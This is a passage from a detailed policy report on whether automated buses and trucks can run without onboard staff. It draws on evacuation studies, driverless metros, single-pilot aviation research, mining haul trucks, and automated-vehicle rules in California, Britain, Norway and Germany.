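Knightley and Avis acknowledge that the ratings are subjective and that most of the people they consulted were existing contacts. They did not assess cost, effectiveness or public acceptance, and they excluded driving and vehicle checks. They also counted every role equally, so dealing with a lost umbrella has the same weight as responding to a heart attack. The six red roles make up 9% of the list but may account for a larger or smaller share of the work or the risk.

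The ratings were also more than a year old when the government released them in June 2025, according to the Department for Transport's *Driver roles and inclusivity* (2025). Software that interprets video has improved quickly since then, so the ratings for noticing things are probably out of date, but those for lifting and carrying are much less so.

### Fire and evacuation

Most of the 66 roles can wait a while without anyone getting hurt, but a fire leaves only minutes to act. *Establishing the Basis for a School Bus Emergency Evacuation Time Standard* (2021) cites research showing that the inside of a bus can burn out in as few as three minutes. A coach may allow longer. In a full-scale experiment at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a tyre fire spread up the side of a coach and broke in through the windows. Once the fire was inside, the area near it became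 unsurvivable within 7 minutes and the rest of the cabin within 11.

Getting everybody off a burning bus can take much of the time available. School Bus Fleet's *School bus fire demo shows importance of evacuation training* describes a demonstration in which adult volunteers, who did not have to undo seat belts, took 1 minute 16 seconds to leave a school bus. If the bus burns out in three minutes, that leaves 104 seconds to detect the fire, stop, open the doors and get people moving. The real margin is smaller because smoke can overcome people well before then, and frightened children would probably be slower than the volunteers.

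Remote staff are more useful in a fire than in a collision. In the Coventry monitoring experiment, the average response time was 13 seconds, an eighth of those 104 seconds. A remote operator could stop the bus, open the doors, tell passengers which way to go and call the fire service. A heat sensor could trigger the first two steps even sooner. Neither the operator nor the sensor could free a jammed seat belt or carry somebody out, and a fire crew will rarely arrive within three minutes.

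Opening the doors does not help passengers leave a coach that is lying on its door side. *Evacuation from coaches* (2022), from the German insurers' association GDV, reports how 62 coaches came to rest after accidents. Thirty-nine were still roughly upright, 5 were tilted and 18 lay on their sides. Twelve lay on their right-hand side with the doors underneath, so people had to leave through roof hatches or the front or rear window.

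The insurers also asked 37 volunteers to walk through a coach tilted by 30 degrees. They took 19 seconds on average, significantly longer than in an upright coach, and only a fifth identified the rear window as a way out. Someone aboard who knows the exits could therefore save time. Lit signs and recorded instructions might provide some of the same help, even if the crash knocked that person unconscious.

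European rules specify the number and size of a coach's exits but, according to GDV, set no time limit for evacuating everyone, unlike the rules for large aircraft. A company that removes the driver therefore does not have to show under those rules that passengers can still get out as quickly as they could with a driver.

Few experiments have directly measured what staff contribute to coach evacuations. *Open Experimental Data-Sets to Reveal Behavioural Insights of High-Deck Coach Evacuations* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) lists 14 sets of coach experiments, most of which measured how quickly people got out through particular exits. One Chinese series varied how much the driver helped, so the effect can be tested. In Huang and colleagues' own experiments, more than half of the passengers left by the rear door, the one furthest from the driver, when both doors were available.

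A fatal fire in Iowa in December 2017 shows that there may be no one aboard who can help in an emergency. NTSB's *School Bus Run-Off-Road and Fire* describes how a school bus driver reversed into a ditch, which blocked the exhaust pipe. As the driver tried to accelerate out, the turbocharger overheated and started a fire that killed the driver and the only passenger, a 16-year-old.

After a fatal school bus crash and fire, the NTSB partly blamed the school district for employing a driver with a known physical impairment that limited their ability to perform emergency duties. According to ISHN's *School bus driver's medical condition a factor in fatal crash, fire*, a chronic back disease had probably made it hard for the driver to get out or help the passenger. The driver was qualified to operate the bus, but an attendant with a healthy back and no driving licence might have been better able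 to help during the fire.

Such emergencies are rare. GDV reports 0.2 deaths per billion passenger-kilometres among people in German buses and coaches, compared with 1.6 for cars, and few of the coach collisions it examined led to fires. But one fire after a motorway collision in 2017 killed 18 people, so the number of deaths in an average year is a poor guide to how many people can die in a single bad evacuation.

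### Illness, assault and loose wheelchairs

In a medical emergency, the driver's main job is to notice it, stop and call for help. Knightley and Avis suggest cameras that detect a collapse. These may miss less obvious emergencies, such as some strokes, and a false alarm would stop the bus and summon an ambulance unnecessarily. Once someone raises the alarm, a remote operator can call an ambulance as well as a driver can and may be better able to give the exact location.

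A remote operator cannot physically treat a passenger. Someone whose heart has stopped needs chest compressions within minutes. On a full bus, another passenger may know how to give them, but a passenger riding alone would have nobody to help. *Compensating for the Absence of a Required Accompanying Person* (2022) sets the standard that a car carrying children or others who need assistance should behave as if a caregiver were operating it. A bus without staff is far from meeting that standard.

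Knightley and Avis rate deterring assault and other bad behaviour yellow because cameras, announcements, robots or even life-size pictures of attendants might replace the driver's presence. They accept that these could stop working once passengers realise that nothing happens to offenders. The rating looks too optimistic, since a picture cannot step between two people or stay with a frightened passenger until the police arrive. But a driver who is watching traffic from a closed cab cannot do much of that either. An attendant who can walk through the bus probably protects passengers better than a driver does.

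Remote staff can speak to an aggressor and call the police, but only if they are watching at the time. An alarm button would help if the victim could reach it.

An unsecured wheelchair can injure its user and others when the bus brakes hard. Securing it requires care rather than speed, because this is done while the bus is at the stop. Knightley and Avis consider a docking station with an automatic seat belt the most feasible replacement for this work, but it is at an early stage of development. Until it works with most wheelchairs, somebody has to fasten the straps and check them.

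### What truck drivers do at the roadside

A truck has no passengers, so its driver's other duties mostly concern the load and the vehicle. US federal rules require drivers to check that the load is secure before setting off, again within the first 50 miles, and then at least every 150 miles or three hours. On Aurora's 1,000-mile route between Fort Worth and Phoenix, that would mean seven checks along the way.

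Drivers do not have to check the cargo in a sealed trailer they have been ordered not to open. Removing the driver therefore makes very little difference to cargo checks on a sealed trailer of parcels. It matters more for steel pipes on an open trailer, where straps can work loose as the load settles. Cameras or tension sensors could detect a loose strap, but somebody would still have to tighten it.

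Drivers also inspect the truck before a trip and notice faults on the way. They may smell a hot brake, see smoke in a mirror or feel a soft tyre through the steering. Sensors can measure tyre pressure and wheel temperature continuously, which is more reliable than a driver's senses, but they detect only the faults engineers anticipated. If a wheel catches fire, a driver with an extinguisher may be able to put the fire out before it reaches the load. A remote operator can stop the truck and call the fire service, but the trailer may be on fire by the time a crew arrives.

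The most urgent roadside duty is warning other traffic, because a stopped truck is a danger to the next car that comes along. Drivers have ten minutes to put out warning triangles, and walking along a highway shoulder to do it is dangerous. Automatic lights, such as the beacons that the US regulator now allows on driverless trucks, can start flashing at once. A machine could well do this job better than a driver, if approaching motorists can see the lights past the trailer and understand them.

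Police officers and fire crews expect to find a driver who can produce documents, explain what is in the trailer and move the truck when asked. A remote operator can handle the documents and the explanation by phone, if the crew knows whom to call. Knowing whom to call matters most when the load is flammable or toxic and the crew has to decide how close to go.

Moving a disabled truck is difficult with or without a driver. A trucker with a burst tyre will often have to wait for a repair service, as would a driverless truck. Having a driver there helps mostly in the first few minutes, when a fire is still small and people in another vehicle may need help.

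### Would passengers board?

A bus without staff could be safe and still fail if people refuse to ride it. *Transit user perceptions of driverless buses* (Dong, DiScenna and Guerra, 2019) surveyed 891 members of a University of Pennsylvania transit-pass scheme in the Philadelphia region. Two-thirds were willing to ride a driverless bus with an employee aboard to monitor the vehicle and help passengers, but only 13% were willing to ride without one. Men and people aged 18 to 34 were more willing than women and older people.

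The two-thirds figure was for an employee who both watched the vehicle and served passengers, so it does not show whether an attendant who cannot drive would reassure people just as well. The survey is also several years old, and most respondents were probably imagining a bus they had never seen. *Willingness to ride and perceptions of autonomous public transit* found that 15% of people in Michigan who rarely or never used public transport embraced the idea of automated buses. A new service might therefore gain some passengers as well as lose some.

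The 13% average does not show how the answer changes after dark, when passengers may worry more about being alone or with a single stranger than about the software. Knightley and Avis warn that without a figure of authority, some people might stop travelling at certain times, or altogether. They expect women, disabled people and minorities to be among the most affected. The lower willingness among women in Philadelphia is consistent with this, but it could equally reflect less trust in the automation.

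People may act differently from how they answer surveys. They do board Tampere's unstaffed buses and Waymo's cars, but neither case shows whether they would ride an ordinary bus without staff. The Tampere bus is small and slow, and robotaxi passengers usually travel alone or with companions they have chosen, not with strangers. CAVForth had two staff on every bus, so its passengers never had to decide whether to ride without them. A better test would compare ridership on the Tampere line before and after the safety driver left, separately for day and evening and for men and women.

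People who depend on buses may also board one they dislike. If the only bus to work has no staff, someone who told a survey they would refuse may ride it anyway and be anxious every evening. Passenger numbers alone would therefore not show whether people accept unstaffed buses.

### A driver or an attendant?

In the TRL study, Knightley and Avis asked which roles need "a driver or onboard attendant", without distinguishing between the two, and did not include driving among those roles. Their findings are a good argument for having somebody aboard, but they provide no evidence that this person must supervise the automation or be able to drive. Deakin (2025), in the trade-press article *Staff-free autonomous coach and bus service potential questioned*, therefore went beyond the findings in taking the study as the strongest evidence yet that removing all "human supervisory presence" is a pipedream.

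Billy Penn (2026) reports that Ben Waxman, a Pennsylvania state representative, is drafting a bill that would require a licensed driver on any automated transit vehicle weighing more than 10,000 pounds (4.5 tonnes). Justifying that requirement would take evidence that the licensed driver prevents collisions or needs to drive the bus manually. Fastening wheelchairs and calming passengers would not justify it, because an attendant can do both without a licence.

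A safety driver cannot easily look after passengers while the bus is moving, because someone who must be ready to brake within a second cannot kneel beside a sick passenger or turn round to watch an argument. A company that gives one person both jobs should expect that person to do one of them badly unless the bus stops first.

Driving skill matters when a bus has stopped somewhere dangerous, such as on a level crossing or beside a burning car. European rules allow an attendant to have the ADS reposition a stopped vehicle at up to 6 km/h, and at that speed a 12-metre bus would clear a 10-metre-wide crossing in about 13 seconds. If the ADS has failed, however, somebody has to steer. Training attendants to drive the bus manually at walking pace would cover many of these cases and should take far less time than training a bus driver.

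An attendant on every bus would use up most of the labour savings companies hope for, although the job might be easier to fill than a driver's. Companies could save more by putting attendants only on late-night services and busy routes, and sending help elsewhere on request. Knightley and Avis found that passengers could book help through an app, but many disabled people do not own a smartphone or do not want to plan every trip in advance. A wheelchair user who had not booked might have to let a bus go and wait for one with an attendant to fasten the straps.

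## Evidence from trains, aircraft and mines

Metro trains have carried passengers with no staff aboard for more than 40 years. *Championing the case for automated metros* (Hernández, 2010) traces the first such lines to Osaka and Kobe in Japan. By the end of 2018, unstaffed lines worldwide covered 1,026 km, according to the *World Report on Metro Automation* (2020) from UITP, the international public transport association. *Unlocking the Full Potential of Automated Metro*, published by RATP Dev, which operates such lines, now puts the total above 2,300 km. Mines run thousands of driverless trucks, while airlines still put two pilots in the cockpit. How far these cases apply to buses and road trucks depends on what took over the work of the person aboard.

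### What replaces a metro driver

Railway engineers sort metros into four grades of automation, which RATP Group's *Automated metros* (2026) describes in plain terms.

| Grade | Who is aboard | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A driver | Drives the train |
| 2 | A driver | Works the doors, watches the track and deals with incidents while the train is under automatic control |
| 3 | A member of staff who is not a driver | Works the doors and deals with incidents |
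| 4 | Nobody | A control centre supervises the trains remotely |

There is also a grade 0, in which the driver runs on sight, as tram drivers do in street traffic. They have to watch the way ahead and be able to stop for whatever is there, and so do bus drivers. On a modern metro, the signalling lets a train move only into track that is free of other trains, so the train does not have to detect them. Software in a driverless bus therefore has to do a job that most driverless metros avoid.

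Metros avoid hitting people mainly by keeping them off the track. Most people killed or injured in European rail accidents in 2016 were hit by moving trains or were at level crossings, according to Stene (2018). A fenced line without crossings removes much of that danger whether or not the trains have drivers, and doors along the platform edge remove more. On line 4 of the Paris metro, which became fully driverless at the end of 2023, RATP Dev reports that trespassing incidents fell to zero in 2024 after platform doors were installed.

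Vancouver's SkyTrain, which has run without drivers since 1986, relied instead on track-level sensors in its stations. McNeil Management Services' *SkyTrain Service Disruptions on July 17 and July 21, 2014* (2014), an independent review, found that each month the sensors raised about 450 alarms and caused almost 275 emergency stops. Most of the alarms were for objects, not people. If all the trains had four cars, there was one emergency stop for roughly every 3,400 km a train travelled. After a stop, an attendant had to reach the platform and look at the track before service could resume. The review raised the concern that so many false alarms were making staff slower to respond.

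Sensors can also miss people. Mick Whelan, of the British train drivers' union Aslef, told Railway Technology about a London Underground driver who saw a child's hand reaching up from the track when every automatic device showed the platform clear. A manager replied that a driverless network would be designed differently. That is fair, since the platform was built for trains with drivers, but a bus company can't redesign city streets, which were also built for vehicles with drivers.

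Platform doors can also endanger passengers. In January 2022, a passenger on a driverless line in Shanghai died after a platform door trapped her and the train struck her, according to the OECD's *Fatal Accident on Shanghai Driverless Metro Due to AI System Failure* (2022).

### Eight seconds in Yokohama

Serious accidents on driverless lines have been rare. The SkyTrain review found that the train control system had caused no accidents in 28 years. Japan has had two serious accidents, one in Osaka in 1993, when a malfunction injured more than 200 people, and one in Yokohama in 2019.

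The Japan Transport Safety Board's *Railway Accident Investigation Report* (2021) explains how the Yokohama train set off backwards from a terminus. A cable carrying the direction signal to the motors had rubbed against a steel edge until it broke, less than an hour before the accident. The motors therefore stayed set to their previous direction. The control system checked a different circuit, which showed the correct direction, and nothing on the train could detect that it was moving the wrong way. Eight seconds later the train hit the buffer at 25 km/h. Seventeen of the 25 passengers were injured, 12 of them seriously.

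A driver would very probably have prevented this. If the train gained speed evenly, a driver who braked three seconds after it moved off would have done so at about 9 km/h with some 20 metres of track left, so even gentle braking would have been enough. The dispatchers in the control room could not have stopped the train in time, because the first sign of trouble on their screens was the emergency brake coming on, when the train was already at the buffer. Station staff were aboard about three minutes after the impact.

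Japan Today's *Driverless trains back on track in Yokohama with drivers* reported that the line reopened with drivers on the trains and about 60% of the usual service. That was a sensible stopgap, but a device that stops a train rolling the wrong way would do the same job without the risk of fatigue. A person aboard is most useful against faults the designers have not anticipated, and becomes less useful as the designers learn of more of them.

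It is harder to say whether driverless metros are safer than metros with drivers. Driverless metros tend to be newer, with more modern signalling and more platform doors, so a lower accident rate would not show that removing the driver had helped.

### Reaching a stopped train

SkyTrain's two breakdowns in July 2014 are better evidence about stoppages. In both, the trains lost contact with the control computers and stopped, as they were designed to. Nobody was hurt, but service took five to six hours to recover.

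On 17 July the first attendant reached a train after 24 minutes. The rules allowed staff to drive only one train by hand at a time, so the other trains had to wait, and some passengers who stayed aboard waited nearly two hours. On 21 July passengers began to let themselves out after about half an hour. When the doors of a train open between stations, the control room has to cut the power to that stretch of track, which stops every other train on it and turns off the ventilation. About 45 attendants and supervisors were on duty for nearly 60 trains.

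The second breakdown began when an electrician caused a short circuit in the control centre. The control room lost its telephones, radio, cameras and public address system, and the staff assumed that the trains had stopped, although they were still running normally. Thirteen minutes later the staff reset the power supply, which shut down the control computers and stopped every train. If they had known the trains were moving, they could have brought them all into stations first.

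The transit planner Jarrett Walker argues in Human Transit's *A Next Step for Autonomous Buses?* (2023) that remote staff speaking over an intercom often understand an emergency better than an employee aboard. That is plausible when one train has a problem and the cameras work. On 21 July, control room staff knew less than any passenger looking out of a window. A bus company that relies on one control room could lose its remote staff in the same way, just when every vehicle needs them.

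The review recommended that staff be able to reach a stopped train within about 20 minutes. In a later shutdown, staff reached 15 of 19 trains in that time, according to Daily Hive's *TransLink apologizes for SkyTrain shutdown, response gets a 'C' grade*, and somebody pried the doors open on three of the other four. SkyTrain's attendants had 49 km of line to cover. Buses are scattered over a whole city, so reaching them within 20 minutes could take more people. But passengers can usually step off a stopped bus onto a pavement, so the wait is much less serious than on an elevated railway.

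### One pilot instead of two

An airliner cannot stop when something goes wrong, and aviation has been far more cautious about removing people. Manufacturers asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to consider letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise while the other sleeps. They had in mind periods of two to two and a half hours with the autopilot on.

EASA commissioned a study of whether this would be as safe as having two pilots at the controls throughout. The study, *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025), drew on published research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of the field and two experiments in realistic Airbus simulators.

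Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not one of them had been resting, although few crews took part. But pilots found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest. Earlier research suggested that thinking can be impaired for up to 35 minutes after waking, and most pilots in one of the experiments had trouble following a rule that the woken pilot should wait before joining in. Another pilot, handling a medical emergency in the cabin alone, chose the wrong airport to divert to. The mistake was noticed only when the second pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together.

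Detecting illness was another difficulty. An earlier simulation suggested that a pilot takes about 90 seconds on average to notice that a colleague is incapacitated. The sensors the team examined were less reliable than a colleague, especially when the signs were subtle.

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, equal safety for solo flying "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". This does not mean that solo flying is dangerous. AIN's *EASA Pauses Its Single Pilot Operations Research* (2025) reported that the agency wanted more research and new technology before going further. Rutten and colleagues could not judge the new systems that manufacturers plan to offer because they had no details of them.

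This study gives limited support for keeping drivers on buses, because it compared one pilot with two, and a bus driver already works without a colleague to check decisions. It is more useful as evidence about backup staff. A pilot woken from sleep needs time to understand what is happening, as does a remote operator who must first be called. The pilot often has that time while the aircraft is cruising, but the operator would not have it if a truck were approaching a stationary car.

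As a next step, EASA wants manufacturers to prove the new cockpit systems on flights that still have two pilots, and only then to consider removing one. This approach would also suit road vehicles.

### What crews rescue and what they make worse

Much of pilots' reputation comes from handling emergencies that nobody had programmed an aircraft to handle. On 15 January 2009, geese disabled both engines of a US Airways Airbus shortly after it took off from New York. The captain judged that the aircraft could not reach a runway and landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes after the bird strike. All 155 people aboard survived. In simulator tests for the NTSB, a pilot who waited a realistic 35 seconds before turning back did not reach the airport.

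The Airbus's autopilot could hold a course, but it could not compare a river with a runway. The automation still helped, because the captain had quickly started a small backup generator that kept the computers that protect the aircraft from stalling fully working. Both the crew and the automation therefore contributed to the rescue. The crew also had more than three minutes, whereas the bus driver in the earlier worked example, with a pedestrian 40 metres ahead, had 1.3 seconds.

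Crews have also turned a manageable failure into a disaster. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of an Air France Airbus over the Atlantic, and the autopilot switched itself off because the readings disagreed. French investigators found that the co-pilot at the controls then pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled. A second co-pilot was in the next seat, and the captain, who had been resting, returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected. None of the three worked out what was wrong in time, and all 228 people aboard died.

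In February of the same year, nine people died when a Turkish Airlines Boeing crashed while approaching Amsterdam. A faulty altimeter had indicated that the aircraft was almost on the ground, so the automatic throttle cut the engines to idle. Three pilots were in the cockpit, including a safety pilot assigned to watch the other two. According to the Dutch Safety Board, they failed to notice the falling speed until the stall warning sounded.

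These accidents fit the laboratory findings on attention, and the pilots had far more training than any safety driver on a minibus. They show that adding another trained person to the cockpit does not reliably compensate for automation that fails without a clear explanation. They are not evidence that the flights would have been safer without pilots, because in both cases the automation failed first.

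### Aircraft flown from the ground

Military and border agencies have flown large aircraft by remote control for decades, often through satellites. A signal that goes up to a satellite in geostationary orbit and down again covers at least 71,600 km, which takes 0.24 seconds. The picture and the pilot's command each make that trip, so the total delay is nearly half a second, not counting delays in the equipment. Because of this delay, the US Air Force long used a crew near the runway, with a direct radio link, to take off and land its Predator drones. A distant crew flew them in between, when a half-second delay mattered little.

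In 2004, Kevin Williams of the US Federal Aviation Administration reviewed accidents involving five types of military drone. Human factors played a part in 21% to 68% of accidents, depending on the type of drone. The range is wide partly because the control stations differed greatly, so a single accident rate for all remote operation would be misleading.

A crash near Nogales, Arizona, in April 2006 shows how a remote pilot can fail to recognize what is wrong with a vehicle. When the console controlling a US border patrol drone froze, the pilot transferred control to the one beside it. A lever on the second console was in the position that cut off the engine's fuel, and the pilot had not followed the checklist that would have caught this. The pilot could see that the drone was losing height but did not know why, whereas someone aboard would surely have noticed that the engine had stopped.

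The pilot then cut the radio link on purpose, because the drone was programmed to climb and circle if it lost contact. It could not climb without an engine, and it crashed. Nobody was hurt. The fallback was designed for a working aircraft that had lost its link. A bus that is supposed to pull over by itself when its connection fails has the same weakness if its steering or brakes have also failed.

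### Haul trucks

Mines have the largest fleets of driverless heavy trucks. Mining Technology counted 3,832 in July 2025, up from 2,080 a year earlier. China had 2,090 and accounted for most of the growth, while Australia had 1,024. The article's forecast of close to 5,000 by the end of 2030 already looks too low. One Chinese supplier, EACON, says it has delivered more than 3,000, and Komatsu has put its 1,000th into service (Skillings, 2026). That Komatsu truck carries 290 tonnes (Pitts, 2026).

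Mines owe their success partly to controlling who comes near the trucks. Low speed alone does not explain it, because a haul truck of that size can reach about 60 km/h. Driverless trucks work in a marked zone that people on foot may not enter while the trucks are running. Other vehicles need permission to enter and carry equipment that reports their position, so the control system can locate them even if a truck's own sensors miss them. Staff in a control room assign the work and deal with trucks that have stopped. Rio Tinto's control room is in Perth, about 1,500 km from its iron ore mines, but the distance does little harm because the staff do not have to brake the trucks.

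The published safety figures come mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Rio Tinto said in 2017 that its driverless trucks had caused no injuries. Caterpillar says that trucks using its system have "safely" travelled nearly 200 million km (124 million miles), but this claim doesn't include an accident count. Even with no deaths, that distance is probably too short to show a death rate below that of human truck drivers on public roads, which could take about 200 million miles. Caterpillar's trucks should also have a far lower death rate than trucks on a highway because they hardly ever meet pedestrians or family cars.

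Separation can still fail where driverless and human-driven vehicles meet. In 2014, a driverless truck at the Jimblebar mine in Western Australia turned across the path of a human-driven water truck, and the two collided. On ordinary roads, driverless vehicles would meet human-driven traffic at every junction.

### City streets and motorways

Metro and mine operators removed onboard staff after gaining control of the vehicles' surroundings, and their vehicles can nearly always stop without endangering anyone. Air traffic controllers provide some control of an airliner's surroundings by keeping aircraft apart, but airliners cannot stop safely in flight, and they still have crews. Roads combine these two conditions differently.

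| Setting | Are other people kept out of the way? | Is it safe to stop? |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless metro | Yes, by fences and often platform doors | Usually, though passengers may wait for hours |
| Mine | Yes, by controlled entry and tracking | Yes |
| Airliner in flight | Mostly, by air traffic control | It cannot stop |
| City bus route | No | Usually, but hard braking can injure standing passengers |
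| Motorway | Mostly, except at roadworks, breakdowns and crashes | Only well clear of the traffic |

A city bus fails the first test because anyone can step into the road at any point. Its software has to recognise people whom a metro's platform doors would keep off the track. The bus does better on the second test, because it is seldom in danger when stopped at the kerb and its passengers can get off.

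A motorway truck, by contrast, meets no crossing traffic and few people on foot, which is why freight companies started on motorways. But a truck that stops in a live lane is a serious hazard, and many stretches have no shoulder wide enough for it. Roadworks put workers beside the traffic and often close the shoulder.

Neither kind of road therefore resembles the places where vehicles have run longest without staff aboard. Waymo's record in open city traffic shows that removing staff is still possible, but a bus company would need software as good as Waymo's and could not rely on the example of metros.

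Operators can make a road somewhat more like a railway. A fenced busway with few crossings would come closest. A low speed limit with compulsory seat belts, as in Tampere, makes sudden stops less dangerous. For trucks, the equivalent would be depots beside the motorway, frequent refuges large enough for a trailer, and live warnings of roadworks. These measures all cost money or limit where the vehicles can go, and an ordinary bus route through a city centre can adopt very few of them.

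## What regulators require and what each side argues

Regulators cannot fence off a city street, so they control the vehicle, where it may run and the company responsible for it. The main rules in California, Britain, Norway and Germany do not permanently require a driver in every automated bus or truck. They differ in what a company must do before removing the driver and in how much they require of remote staff.

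### California starts with a safety driver

On 28 April 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) lifted its ban on automated vehicles weighing 10,001 pounds (4.5 tonnes) or more. According to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), a company must test with a safety driver, then without one, before it can apply to run a commercial service. Heavy vehicles must drive 500,000 miles in each test phase, ten times as many as cars.

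California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* lets a company count up to 400,000 miles driven in other states toward each phase if it files the same reports for those miles. Ten trucks that each covered 100,000 miles a year could drive the remaining 100,000 in California in about five weeks, so the mileage is a modest hurdle for a company with a fleet in Texas.

The mileage requirement is also limited evidence of safety. By the rule of three, a million miles without a crash across both phases would rule out only rates above 3 crashes per million miles. Human-driven trucks have about 2.6, so even a perfect record would not quite show that the autonomous trucks crash less often than average. A safety driver may also have prevented crashes during half of those miles. The DMV therefore also asks for a safety case, which it may ask outside experts to review.

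California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* treats remote drivers much like drivers in a cab. Anyone who drives a truck remotely needs the right licence for it and a good driving record, and must take the usual drug tests and keep to the usual limits on working hours. A remote assistant needs a driving licence and training for each type of request, but the rule does not specify which country must have issued the licence.

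Both kinds of remote staff must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path. This is useful on a city street but dangerous on a freeway, where the vehicle would stop in a lane of moving traffic.

Companies running driverless trucks must also have a dedicated telephone line for the emergency services. Remote staff who know the truck's situation must answer it within 30 seconds. This should help a fire crew standing beside a stopped truck, though it won't help in fast incidents. The time limit covers only answering the call, not moving the truck.

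California sets no maximum latency, but before testing without a driver, a company must give the DMV its average and maximum latency and describe how it tested that the service is safe despite the delays. Aurora did not give Senator Markey a latency figure, but it will have to give one to the DMV. California also sets no fixed number of vehicles per assistant. A company must explain how it decides how many assistants to have on duty.

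California's rules are far more permissive for trucks than for buses. Companies may not test or deploy heavy passenger vehicles, except buses under 14,001 pounds (6.4 tonnes) that carry at most 15 people and run in partnership with a public body or university. They could not test a full-size automated bus like those in Scotland on California roads, even with a safety driver at the wheel.

Aurora and Kodiak received the first truck permits in August. These permits require a safety driver and keep the trucks off roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less unless they are on a direct route between destinations (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

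### Beacons instead of warning triangles

The most important recent change in US federal rules is a five-year exemption from the requirement that drivers set out warning triangles after a truck has stopped. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) granted it on 7 October 2026. It covers Aurora and any other company with Level 4 trucks that notifies the agency and meets the conditions.

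*FMCSA clears way for driverless trucks to replace warning triangles with flashing beacons* (2026) lists the main conditions. The truck must have flashing amber beacons high on the cab, visible to motorists from the front and rear. The beacons must come on within five minutes of a stop, half the time a driver is allowed for putting out triangles. The ordinary hazard lights must stay on too. Companies must report within five days any crash that happens while a truck should be using its beacons.

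The agency had refused a similar request in December 2024 because it lacked "necessary monitoring controls". Aurora sued, then dropped the case after receiving a temporary waiver. Land Line's *FMCSA exemption gives driverless trucks a green light* (2026) reports that the new application drew more than 400 comments. The American Trucking Associations supported it, while truck safety groups and the Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents truckers who own their vehicles, opposed it.

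OOIDA asked what would happen if the truck lay on its side or its lights failed. FMCSA replied that warning triangles fall over too, and that drivers sometimes put them in the wrong place or are too badly hurt to set them out. It also said it had no data suggesting that beacons fail more often than triangles. This is a fair answer to the objection, but a lack of data is weak support for a finding that beacons and triangles are equally safe.

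Hills and bends are a better reason to doubt that a beacon on the cab can replace warning triangles. If a truck has stopped just beyond a crest or bend, the ordinary rule requires the driver to place a triangle up to 500 feet back, which gives a car at 65 mph up to about five extra seconds of warning. A beacon hidden by the hill or bend can't give that early warning. On a straight road, a triangle 100 feet behind the truck adds only about one second, and a bright beacon may be visible from much further away.

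A cargo-van driver, Kostas Giannoulias, has challenged the earlier waivers in a federal appeals court. On 5 October the court refused to suspend them, and that same day Giannoulias asked it to reconsider, citing material that a current Aurora employee had allegedly supplied. His petition predates the five-year exemption, so a ruling on the waivers might not affect the exemption.

### Britain, Norway and Germany

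Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 created a permit of up to five years for automated passenger services. The permit can cover a vehicle that drives itself or a trial intended to develop one, so it can apply to a bus with a safety driver or a bus without staff. A service that resembles a taxi also needs consent from the local licensing authority, and some bus-like services need consent from the body that runs the local bus franchise.

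The Act does not require an attendant, but ministers must consider whether a service would improve understanding of how to serve older and disabled passengers, and permit holders must publish reports on how they serve these passengers. Ministers can also attach conditions to a permit, which could include having staff aboard, so the protection for a wheelchair user will depend on the individual permit.

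Norway also decides case by case. Under a law in force since 2018, a company needs permission to test a self-driving vehicle, and testing is supposed to advance gradually as the technology matures. The conditions can be fitted closely to one service, as in Stavanger, where the permission covers only selected sections of the route. But a company planning a different route can learn little from them about what it will have to do.

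German law has separate rules for two remote jobs, one of which is the technical supervisor. Since 2021, the Road Traffic Act has allowed Level 4 vehicles to run without a driver in approved areas if a technical supervisor is available. The supervisor must be able to deactivate the vehicle and approve manoeuvres that the ADS proposes, and must contact the passengers after a minimal risk manoeuvre. A 2022 ordinance required a technical qualification, such as an engineering degree. This seems to be more than most control-room work needs, and could make supervisors harder to recruit than drivers.

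Remote driving comes under another ordinance, which began a five-year trial on 1 December 2025. The remote driver controls one vehicle at a time, but remote driving can still save labour if the driver switches to another vehicle while the first is parked.

| Rules | Person aboard | Person elsewhere | Vehicles per remote operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, trucks | Safety driver in the first test phase | Remote staff who answer emergency calls within 30 s | No fixed limit |
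| US beacon exemption | None required | Not covered | Not covered |
| Britain, passenger permits | Depends on the permit | Depends on the permit | No limit in the Act |
| Norway, test permits | Depends on the permit | Depends on the permit | Depends on the permit |
| Germany, Level 4 | None required | Technical supervisor | No fixed limit |
| Germany, remote driving | None required | Remote driver | One at a time |

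Neither Britain's Act nor California's rules set a latency limit in milliseconds. Germany's Road Traffic Act requires Level 4 vehicles to have a sufficiently stable and secure radio link, but it gives no figure either. Omitting a numerical limit is defensible for remote assistance, but setting one would make sense for remote driving.

A fixed number of vehicles per assistant would be a crude rule, because the workload depends on how often the vehicles need help. Regulators could instead limit how long a vehicle or passenger waits for an answer, including when many vehicles call at once. California's 30-second rule sets such a limit for the emergency services, but passengers need a similar guarantee.

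### Attempts to keep a human aboard

California's legislature has passed two bills requiring a trained human in heavy automated vehicles, AB 316 in 2023 and AB 2286 in 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed both, arguing that the DMV already had the authority it needed. Bonk (2026), in *The California Teamsters union is suing the state over self-driving trucks*, mentions the vetoes and notes that Xavier Becerra, then running for governor, favoured human drivers. Newsom's term ends in January 2027, and his successor might sign a third bill.

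The Teamsters, the union behind much of this campaign, petitioned a judge in Alameda County on 5 August 2026 to set aside the new rules and stop the DMV from enforcing them. The case was still pending at the end of August.

The legal argument is about the rule's economic impact. California agencies must assess a rule's impact in detail if it will cost or benefit the state more than $50 million in a year. The DMV put the cost at $5.8 million. Riquelmy, in *Union sues California over plans to fast-track autonomous trucks*, reports that the union estimates almost $288 million in direct costs in the first year, or almost $576 million with indirect costs. CBS News' *Teamsters sue California DMV over driverless truck rules* attributes much of the gap to what each side counted. The union alleges that the DMV looked mainly at the cost of reporting data and left out trucks, buildings, testing and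 staff.

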